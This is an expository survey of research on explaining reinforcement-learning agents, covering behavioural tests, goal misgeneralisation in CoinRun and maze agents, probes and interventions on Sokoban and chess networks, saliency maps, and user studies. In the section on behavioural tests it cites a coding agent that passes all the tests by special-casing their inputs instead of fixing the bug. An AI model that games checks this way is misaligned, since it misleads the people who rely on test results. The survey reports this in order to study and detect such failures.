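Déletang and colleagues applied the same approach to two agents that seem to remember something. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the end, when it can no longer see the tile. Both agents turned the right way in at least 97% of runs. One has an internal memory, and the other has none, so it must store the information somewhere else. Déletang and colleagues suspected that it follows the wall on the correct side. To test this, they pushed each agent across to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with a memory still turned correctly with probability 0.996. The agent without one did so with probability 0.107 after a push in one direction and 0.004 after a push in the other. These results rule out the explanation that both agents were remembering the tile.

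Déletang and colleagues tested another pair of agents, which collect a reward in a square room. One of them had trained only with rewards in the southern part of the room. When the reward was in the south, the agents succeeded with probability 0.988 and 0.965, which was consistent with both having learned to find a reward anywhere. When the researchers moved the reward around the room, the agent trained only on southern rewards succeeded at a rate of 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The other agent scored at least 0.985 everywhere. Moving the reward ruled out the explanation that both had learned the general skill, and reporting success by region showed where the weaker agent would fail, which an average would have hidden.

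In the third of these cases, the analyst has only one transcript and can't rerun the agent. Two identical rooms each contain a red and a green reward, but only one room is open. The agent goes in and takes the red reward. To estimate whether it would have taken red in the other room, Déletang and colleagues trained a reference population of two agents, one to collect red rewards and one to collect green. They assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either kind. The transcript raises the probability that it is a red-collector to 0.996. A red-collector takes red about 99.6% of the time, so the probability that the agent would have taken red in the other room is 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992.

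The rival explanation is that the agent collects green rewards and took the red one by mistake. The calculation makes this very unlikely, but it can't rule out kinds of agent missing from the population. An agent that takes red in one room and green in the other would fit the transcript perfectly. The 0.992 is therefore only as reliable as the analyst's reasons for believing the agent belongs to the population.

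In the last case, two agents, blue and red, step left or right at the same time. One leads by moving at random, and the other tries to copy it but acts randomly 10% of the time. Either could be copying the other, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 however long someone watches them. When Déletang and colleagues forced red to step left, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.823 if blue stepped right and fell to 0.361 if blue stepped left.

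These figures follow from Bayes' rule. A leader ignores the push and goes right half the time. If an imitator goes the wrong way about 10% of the time, the probability that blue is the leader is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 after a step to the right and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 after a step to the left. A single step to the left is weak evidence against blue as the leader, because a leader would also go left half the time. But if blue matched red in ten separate pushes, the probability that blue was leading would be about 0.3%.

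### CoinRun and the search for the agent's goal

Experiments by Langosco and colleagues from the same year made goal misgeneralisation a standard topic. Their CoinRun agent ignored the coin and could have been following either "move right" or "move to the wall at the end".

The agent's network had two outputs, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher near the wall at the end of a level than elsewhere, and across 950 images, they were about the same with and without a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the agent had learned to seek the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The actor had therefore learned to move right, although the critic that helped to train it estimated more reward near the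 wall.

An experiment like this needs a baseline, since an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Their agent collected the coin slightly more often when it was visible. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a simple script that moves and jumps to the right without looking for anything. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the script in 55.50%, so the agent's rate alone is weak evidence of even a partial interest in coins. The paper suggests that the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava.

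The wrong goal can also be a step towards the right one. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. Collecting keys had helped when they were scarce, and the agent seemed to have learned it as a goal in itself.

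Later work looked at what prevents the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a replication of CoinRun in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. But in a maze with cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the area where the cheese could appear before their agent stopped relying on its location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examined methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. In grid worlds, these methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than picking levels at random, although they didn't always find the policy the theory recommends.

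Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved the agents' performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask asked only after the agent had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent doesn't represent the coin internally at all. If so, it would be misleading to say that the agent prefers the wall to the coin, because it would have no representation of the coin to compare with the wall.

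### A preference for colour that depended on the seed

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line. It preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seemed to go by colour rather than shape. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the comparison was flawed. The software shrinks each image before the agent gets it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most of the agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, which by the earlier reasoning means they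 went by shape.

The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by its red component, its green component, or both, and training rewards all of these equally. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the agents that chose the green line had learned to look for green. If so, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since yellow contains green. Across the agents, one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, a fairly strong relationship that still leaves room for other factors. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have mattered to it.

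"It goes by colour" was therefore a reasonable summary of the original test but didn't reliably predict the next one. The experiment had separated the two proposed hypotheses, but both used human concepts that didn't match how the agent distinguishes objects. Because behaviour also depends on the seed, an explanation may be true of one trained agent and false of another from the same training procedure. Some differences are rare. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

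Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, made this kind of test systematic. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 runs for each pair. To see whether the choices followed a pattern, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

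P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, because each agent had only ever had one object to reach in a maze. A short list of scores can therefore serve as an explanation that predicts choices the analyst hasn't seen, although it doesn't show why the agent has those preferences.

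The order of training was part of the reason. Features of the first object an agent learned to reach kept their value after training on the second, even if the second object didn't share them. When the two objects had a feature in common, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Swapping the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. An analyst who knows an agent's training history should include its earlier goals among the hypotheses. Brown and Young also found that shape usually counted for more than colour, the reverse of the result in the original maze. This is another reason not to assume that an explanation of one kind of agent applies to another.

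### The argument for behavioural tests

Evaluations usually measure how often an agent succeeds. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is not enough for systems that act over many steps, and that developers should also test how agents behave. They borrow the term *equifinality* from the behavioural sciences for cases where different processes lead to the same result. In one of their examples, two coding agents working on a bug both pass all the tests, but one has repaired the underlying fault and the other has written special cases for the inputs the tests use.

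They define the problem formally. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and let φ(π) be a property somebody cares about, such as its strategy. If two policies have the same M but different φ, the score doesn't identify the property. A behavioural test is a further measurement B, taken from the agents' transcripts, such that

φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) implies B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂).

In the T-maze, M is the success rate in ordinary runs, about 0.99 for both agents, and φ is the cue they follow. The success rate when the experimenter forces the pill's location can serve as B, because it is about 0.5 for one agent and 0.996 for the other.

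The definition is too weak for an analyst's purposes, because a measurement that gave a different result for every policy would satisfy it. Such a measurement would give different values even for two policies with the same strategy, so the analyst would learn nothing about which strategy either one used. A useful test also has to give similar results for agents that are alike in the respect that matters.

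Two comparisons of robot controllers show why such tests are needed. Cherep and colleagues cite a controller restricted to full power or none that matched the benchmark scores of conventional controllers, though its jerky movements could damage a real machine. In another comparison, a simple rhythmic controller was competitive with learned walking policies on the usual benchmarks. Sensor noise made the learned policies much worse, but the simple controller, which used no sensors, kept working.

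Cherep and colleagues argue that using more scores would not be enough, because two policies can match on a whole list of scores and still differ in strategy, and because nobody can add a score for a property before identifying it. Behavioural tests share this second limitation, since someone has to suspect that an agent follows the floor before testing for it, but tests with controlled changes can then confirm or reject the suspicion. Cherep and colleagues want researchers to build environments that allow such changes, and companies to check how an agent succeeds before releasing it. Much of their case concerns language-model agents, to which the same logic applies.

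### What the method needs to work

The method's main advantage is that its explanations are readable from the start, because people choose the variables. A person can understand and use the explanation "Agent A follows the floor" without knowing anything about neural networks. The analyst also needs no access to the network, so the same experiment works on agents with quite different designs.

These experiments require control over the agent's surroundings, though. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for when an analyst can only watch. The analyst describes situations in simple terms and counts which actions the agent takes in each one and where they lead. The analyst then proposes desires, such as delivering soup in a cooking task, and calculates how well the agent's behaviour fits them. This can show that a proposed desire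 fits badly or covers only some of what the agent does. But if the analyst watched agent A only in its ordinary T-mazes, "it wants the pill" would fit almost perfectly.

Even with full control, the analyst has to think of the right hypothesis. Déletang and colleagues call this the main challenge and concede that the floor in their T-maze was easy to spot. They had also trained each pair of agents to differ in the way they were testing, so there was always a difference to find. Their cases show that the right experiment can separate two explanations, but not how often an analyst who didn't already know the answer would think of it.

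The work is also laborious, because each case needed its own environment, variables, causal model and experiment. An environment with ten two-valued features has 1,024 combinations, so running each one 1,000 times would take more than a million runs. Randomizing all the features together takes far fewer runs and gives the average effect of each feature. But averages can hide effects that depend on combinations, as when a key is useful only if the door is closed. Déletang and colleagues were unsure whether much of this work could be automated.

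They also gave no confidence intervals, which they acknowledge could lead an analyst to underestimate the chance of a failure. This hardly affects the main T-maze result. If about 500 runs had the pill on the left, the 95% interval around 0.536 would be roughly 0.49 to 0.58, far below 0.996. Other figures are less certain. In the key-and-door case, agent B has an estimated success rate of 0.445 when it leaves the key behind of its own accord. Because it almost never does so, the estimate probably rests on a few runs, plus the two imaginary ones from the prior.

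Intervals matter most for rare failures. An agent that succeeds in all of 250 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1.2%, the upper end of the 95% interval. If the hospital's robot passed 500 doors a day, that rate would mean about six failures a day. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, in surroundings that match the hospital in every respect the robot responds to.

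## Experiments that change the agent's internal state

Some explanations concern what happens inside an agent. Suppose two agents solve the same puzzles equally well, one by working out its moves in advance and the other by reacting to familiar patterns. An analyst can look for a puzzle on which they would behave differently, but an agent that has learned enough reactions can behave like a planner on any puzzle the analyst tries. An analyst with access to the network can test the explanation more directly, first using a probe to check whether the activations contain a concept, such as the agent's next few moves, and then changing the activations to check whether the agent uses it.

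### Reading a concept, then changing it

A linear probe has a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k, with one weight per activation. If g is the list of activations, the probe's score for answer k is wₖ · g, which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. To push the network towards answer k, the analyst can add the weights to the activations:

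g′ = g + wₖ.

Suppose a probe on the hospital robot's network uses two activations, with weights (1, −1) for "red door". At a grey door the activations are (0.2, 0.9), so the score is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Adding the weights to the activations gives (1.2, −0.1) and a score of 1.3, which the probe classifies as red. If the robot stops for red paint, it should now stop at the grey door.

Without this second step, a successful probe proves little, because the network may represent the door's colour without using it. A probe with enough weights may also compute the concept from simpler information. Or it may have learned to detect something that occurs alongside the concept. For example, every red door in the hospital has a sign, so a probe trained on the hospital's records could detect the sign and still score perfectly on redness.

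That last mistake can also spoil the intervention. If the probe's weights for "red" partly detect the sign, adding them to the network's internal state also pushes it towards "sign". A robot that stops only for signs would then stop, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it was responding to the red paint. Training the probe on doors where colour and sign vary separately can fix this.

### Does a Sokoban agent plan?

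In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that plays the game well, although they gave it no model of how the game works. DRC solves more levels when forced to wait a few steps before moving. The extra time would help an agent that plans, but it might also help one that relies on a complicated set of learned habits.

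Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside such an agent to find out which it was. Theirs solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen in training. They defined planning by three conditions: the agent forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They hypothesised that the network represents its plan as two concepts for each square of the grid:

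- the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues took them from the rest of the transcript. A probe that predicts these labels correctly early in a level is predicting the agent's behaviour.

The DRC network has three layers, which it runs through three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square. The main probes used only the 32 numbers for the square they were predicting. With five possible answers, each probe has 160 weights, too few to do much calculation of its own.

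Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is seldom wrong when it gives that answer. Averaging F1 over the five answers stops a probe from scoring well by always answering "never". The averages were 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's moves and 0.87 to 0.93 for the boxes, depending on the layer. Probes that used the same square of the board instead of the activations averaged 0.23 for the moves and 0.25 for the boxes.

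That comparison is a fairly weak test, because a single square of the board doesn't show where the boxes are. When the probes used a patch of nine squares, the averages from the board rose to 0.46 and 0.52, while those from the activations rose much less. The network had therefore gathered information from across the board and stored it at the relevant square, but this doesn't show that it used the information.

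The readings for a whole board usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the readings became better predictions of what it later did. In some levels, the readings showed a short route at first, then a longer one when the short route was blocked. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the rest of the evidence because they depend on people's interpretation of a few pictures.

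### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the weights for "never" at squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They designed 25 levels with routes for the agent and 25 with routes for a box, and rotated and reflected each design to give eight versions. As a control, they repeated the interventions with random weights of similar size.

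| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random weights often worked too. With only two sensible routes, anything that steers the agent away from one is likely to send it down the other. The random results also had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The box result in layer 1 is therefore only modest evidence, but the gap between 80.6% and 4.1% in layer 3 is hard to explain unless the network uses the concept.

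Another experiment made the agent play better. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them unaided, but it solved most if it could wait first. Adding parts of the right plan to its activations let it solve levels without waiting. Improving the agent's play is more persuasive than diverting it to a worse route, because many kinds of damage make an agent play worse and very few make it play better. In layer 2, however, adding the plan for the box worked no better than adding random weights.

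The planning hypothesis could have failed in several ways. The probes might have done no better on the activations than on the board, the readings might not have improved with extra time, or random weights might have diverted the agent as often as trained ones. A rival hypothesis, that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions such as "left, left, up, right", did fail. If it were true, a probe should be able to predict which action the agent will take in a given number of steps. Bush and colleagues trained probes for one to ten steps ahead. Although these had 64 times as many weights as the main probes, they did only slightly better than the comparison on the raw board. Bush and colleagues regard the action-list hypothesis as falsified, but strictly the result rules out only a list that a linear probe can read.

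### Good predictions with little effect

A second group worked on the same question at the same time, with its own DRC agent and harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a more precise intervention. For a probe with weights p and activations h, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

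h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p).

If the score is already above α, nothing changes. They then measured how often the agent's next action changed accordingly.

| What the probe reads | F1 | Interventions that worked, on average | Interventions that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
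| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted well but had almost no influence on what the agent did. The first step alone would have suggested that the agent used all four concepts. The best-case column counts a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because the agent tended to avoid pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck.

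Intervening on the agent's own direction had little effect in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, yet Bush and colleagues diverted the agent in up to 98.8% of cases. Bush and colleagues supplied a complete second route and kept suppressing the entire first one, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations at one square, leaving the old plan in place at the others. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores a concept, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

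The probes also helped to explain why the agent walks in a circle at the start of some levels without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that circling gives the network time to finish its plan. If so, the plan should be poor when the circling starts, and the box probe's F1 was indeed lower then (51%) than at comparable moments elsewhere (68%). The F1 then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times.

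Experiments on the agent's behaviour supported the explanation. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still for six steps before acting, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these agents replaced many of their circles with waiting. Some circles remained and may have been accidental. Without the probe, an analyst could easily have attributed all the circling to poor training.

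### From the plan to the weights that build it

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes how the network builds its plan. Each layer of the DRC network has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. The group inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as "path channels", which hold the plan directly. For instance, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there.

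Changing these channels worked better than changing activations along a probe's weights. It succeeded in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They say the rate is lower for the agent's movements because the channels for those movements matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

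Taufeeque and colleagues also erased the information that the channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because erasing more channels could do more damage whatever they contain, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, as they had claimed, although the 10.5% drop shows that the other channels also contribute.

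The weights between channels show how a plan grows. Some weights copy a value from one square to the next in the channel's direction, extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. To test this suppression, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

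This bears on whether the agent searches, that is, generates several plans, evaluates each, and chooses the best. The 2024 paper found no mechanism for comparing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search. The later paper did find competition between routes, and it likens the strength of a path to an estimate of value. But each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so if strength measured expected reward, it should be lower for longer paths, and it isn't.

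The agent still usually takes the shorter of two routes, because a shorter path connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the other path. "It prefers short routes" therefore describes the agent's behaviour well but doesn't explain it well. The explanation "it takes the first route to connect" also predicts exceptions, and Taufeeque and colleagues used it to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

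In another test, they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10 × 10 grids solve a 40 × 40 level. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random seeds. This addresses one concern from the experiments on colour and shape, where the explanation could change with the seed.

### Moving the target of a maze-solving agent

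The Sokoban studies built on earlier work with a simpler network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

Mini and colleagues began by predicting the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a square where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They used the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese, and the distance between those same two points along the maze. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps,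 so cheese attracts the agent more when it is close by on the screen, even if the path to it is long.

Next, they looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To test these, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels only carry the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the choice point in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place. This suggests the channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with something else. Because the replacement values came from real runs, the swap is also less likely to push the network into a state it would never reach by itself than adding a large number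 is.

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often headed for the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the chosen square and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

a kind of average probability per step. Over all squares of small mazes, this came to 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These are modest figures. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at each of ten steps would follow the whole path only about 1% of the time. Places far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to send it to.

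Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that Mini and colleagues hadn't found. Still, the experiment shows that the agent has a representation of the cheese that affects its choices, even though it often goes to the corner. Behaviour alone couldn't show this, because an agent that runs past the cheese might have no representation of it, as Trinh and colleagues suspected of the coin in CoinRun.

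### Human concepts and look-ahead in chess

Chess allows a harder test than the simple games the maze and Sokoban networks learned, because people have developed concepts for it over centuries and the best programs play far better than people do. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether its network had nevertheless learned human concepts.

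"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used linear probes on the network's activations to predict many concepts, ranging from the presence of a passed pawn (one with no enemy pawns in its way) to an overall evaluation of the position. Probing every block of the network at many points in training showed what the network had learned, when, and where. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board. Many also appeared at about the same early stage of training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing fast. A second training run developed in much the same way.

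McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces counted most, and subtler concepts such as the king's safety became important only later. A chess player can follow this development, but McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Testing causation by changing the board would require positions that differ in only one concept, and it is hard to make a king safer without moving pieces that matter for other reasons.

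In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. Such programs normally combine a network with a separate search through possible moves, so an analyst can't tell from strong play whether the network itself looks ahead. To investigate this, they used *activation patching*. The analyst runs the network on one position, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on a slightly different position, and checks whether the output changes. If it consistently does, those activations matter for the choice of move.

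Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network represents future moves. Bush and colleagues point out that this is a narrower claim than saying the network plans. A network could work out a likely continuation without comparing it with others or revising it. The 2025 Sokoban work addressed the wider question of whether a network plans, though in a much simpler game.

### Explanations read off heat maps

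An older, popular method produces a *saliency map*, a heat map of the pixels that most influence what an agent does. Some versions calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others blur or cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Researchers have used these maps to explain why an agent failed (for example, because it was looking at the wrong part of the screen) and what strategy it had learned.

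Such explanations go beyond what the map shows. Suppose a map of the hospital robot's camera image is bright over the warning sign on a red door. An analyst may conclude that the robot stops because it recognises the sign. The map shows only that pixels in that area matter, and they might matter because they are red, at a certain height, or next to the glass. To test the explanation, the analyst has to move the sign. If the explanation is right, the bright area should move with the sign, and the robot should drive past the door that no longer has one. If the bright area stays where it was, the robot was not responding to the sign itself.

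Atrey, Clary and Jensen applied this logic in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They took published explanations that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents and tested them by changing the game, to see whether the agents and maps responded as the explanations predicted. They concluded that the maps are useful for finding hypotheses but don't establish them. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, cites their study as showing that saliency maps can mislead people about agents. It likewise recommends using the maps for exploration and more rigorous methods for testing. Bush and colleagues decided against using saliency maps for Sokoban because people's interpretations of them can be subjective.

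McGrath and colleagues cite an image-recognition study in which saliency maps from a trained network and an untrained one looked the same. A map can therefore seem sensible because it highlights the prominent objects in a picture, whether or not the network has learned anything about them. User studies can test whether saliency maps help people predict what an agent will do.

The same warning applies to probes, so the Sokoban and maze studies, which include interventions, provide stronger evidence than the probing of AlphaZero.

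### Concepts that the analyst doesn't have

The clearest results come from networks that are relatively easy to study. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters and the maze network 3.5 million, while language-model agents run on networks with billions. Both small networks also keep a separate set of activations for each part of the grid, so the researchers knew where to look for representations of a plan or of the cheese's location. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

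People also chose nearly all the concepts. A probe for "box push direction" can test whether the network represents that concept, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought of. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label, because Taufeeque and colleagues could find no pattern in them. McGrath and colleagues could only partly reconstruct AlphaZero's knowledge from human concepts. The rest may be noise or chess knowledge that people don't have. This is a problem for safety because an unfamiliar concept could cause behaviour that nobody expects. A program that proposes and runs the experiments would test more concepts, but would not by itself make the new ones intelligible.

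One way around the problem is to start from the activations. McGrath and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Without using human concepts, they split AlphaZero's activations into recurring components, then looked for what each one responded to. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, went further and looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have.

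Researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then searched its activations for directions that might represent concepts. They kept a candidate only if they could teach it to another AI agent and if it was new, which they checked by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. Because they had no words for these concepts, they turned each one into a set of puzzles. They then had four of the world's top grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions, to test whether people could understand and apply the ideas.

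This partly answers the worry about missing concepts by showing that a search can begin without a human hypothesis, and that examples can convey a concept nobody has named. But the students were four of the best players in the world, and an explanation that only they can follow is of little use to anyone else who has to supervise a system. Schut and colleagues also considered only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the activations, and used a single concept to explain each plan. They would have missed ideas that the network stores in a more complicated form, or that matter only in combination.

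## Studies of whether explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful and still be of no help to the person who receives it. Researchers test this by explaining an agent to people and then asking them questions about it. At the hospital, they might tell one group of nurses that the robot stops for warning signs, tell another group nothing, and compare the groups on four outcomes:

- *Prediction*: can the nurses say whether the robot will stop at the next door?
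- *Finding flaws*: do they notice that the robot is unsafe near doors without signs?
- *Calibrated trust*: do they rely on the robot where it is dependable and step in where it isn't? Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, describes trust as a willingness to let a system decide. Trust is calibrated if that willingness matches how well the system performs.
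- *Satisfaction*: do they find the explanation clear and complete?

Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on the others.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people in a laboratory, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with whatever explanation their group received.

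One group saw saliency maps. Another saw *reward bars*, which split the agent's Q-value for an action into the types of reward it expects:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a).

One bar might stand for destroying an enemy fort and another for damaging a friendly one, so a person can see which gains and losses determined the agent's decision. Another group saw both maps and bars, and a control group saw only the agent's actions and their results.

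At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Participants who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). But no group got better at predicting the agent's decisions as the game went on, and at three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, whether each object was a friend, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

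Three decision points are weak evidence by themselves. If the ranking of the four groups were random each time, this pattern would appear at three or more of 14 decision points about one time in ten. But the timing data also suggest that the extra information overloaded people. At every decision point, participants who saw both explanations took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time each explanation added when shown alone. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

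How much an explanation helped also depended on the decision. At four points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could improve accuracy only a little. At another point, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, and most people failed to predict this. Of those who did predict it, 68% had seen reward bars, compared with about half of all participants.

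### Causal explanations

Madumal and colleagues found a clearer gain in prediction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). Their agent played the strategy game StarCraft II. They specified by hand which game variables affect which others, and their software learned the size of those effects while the agent trained. Participants could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. One explanation was that the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks because it needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

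The study had 120 online participants in four equal groups. After watching five clips with their group's explanations, they saw eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
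| None | 8.53 |

Only the simpler causal explanation was significantly better than no explanation. A person who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and the group without explanations scored only slightly higher. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the mean scores were 10.90 with the simpler causal explanation and 8.47 without an explanation, or about 68% and 53% of predictions correct.

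Participants didn't seem to notice how much they had learned. Those who received causal explanations rated the explanations higher for sufficient detail, but they didn't rate their own understanding of the agent significantly higher than the other groups did. Trust didn't differ significantly between groups either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case participants were right not to trust it more.

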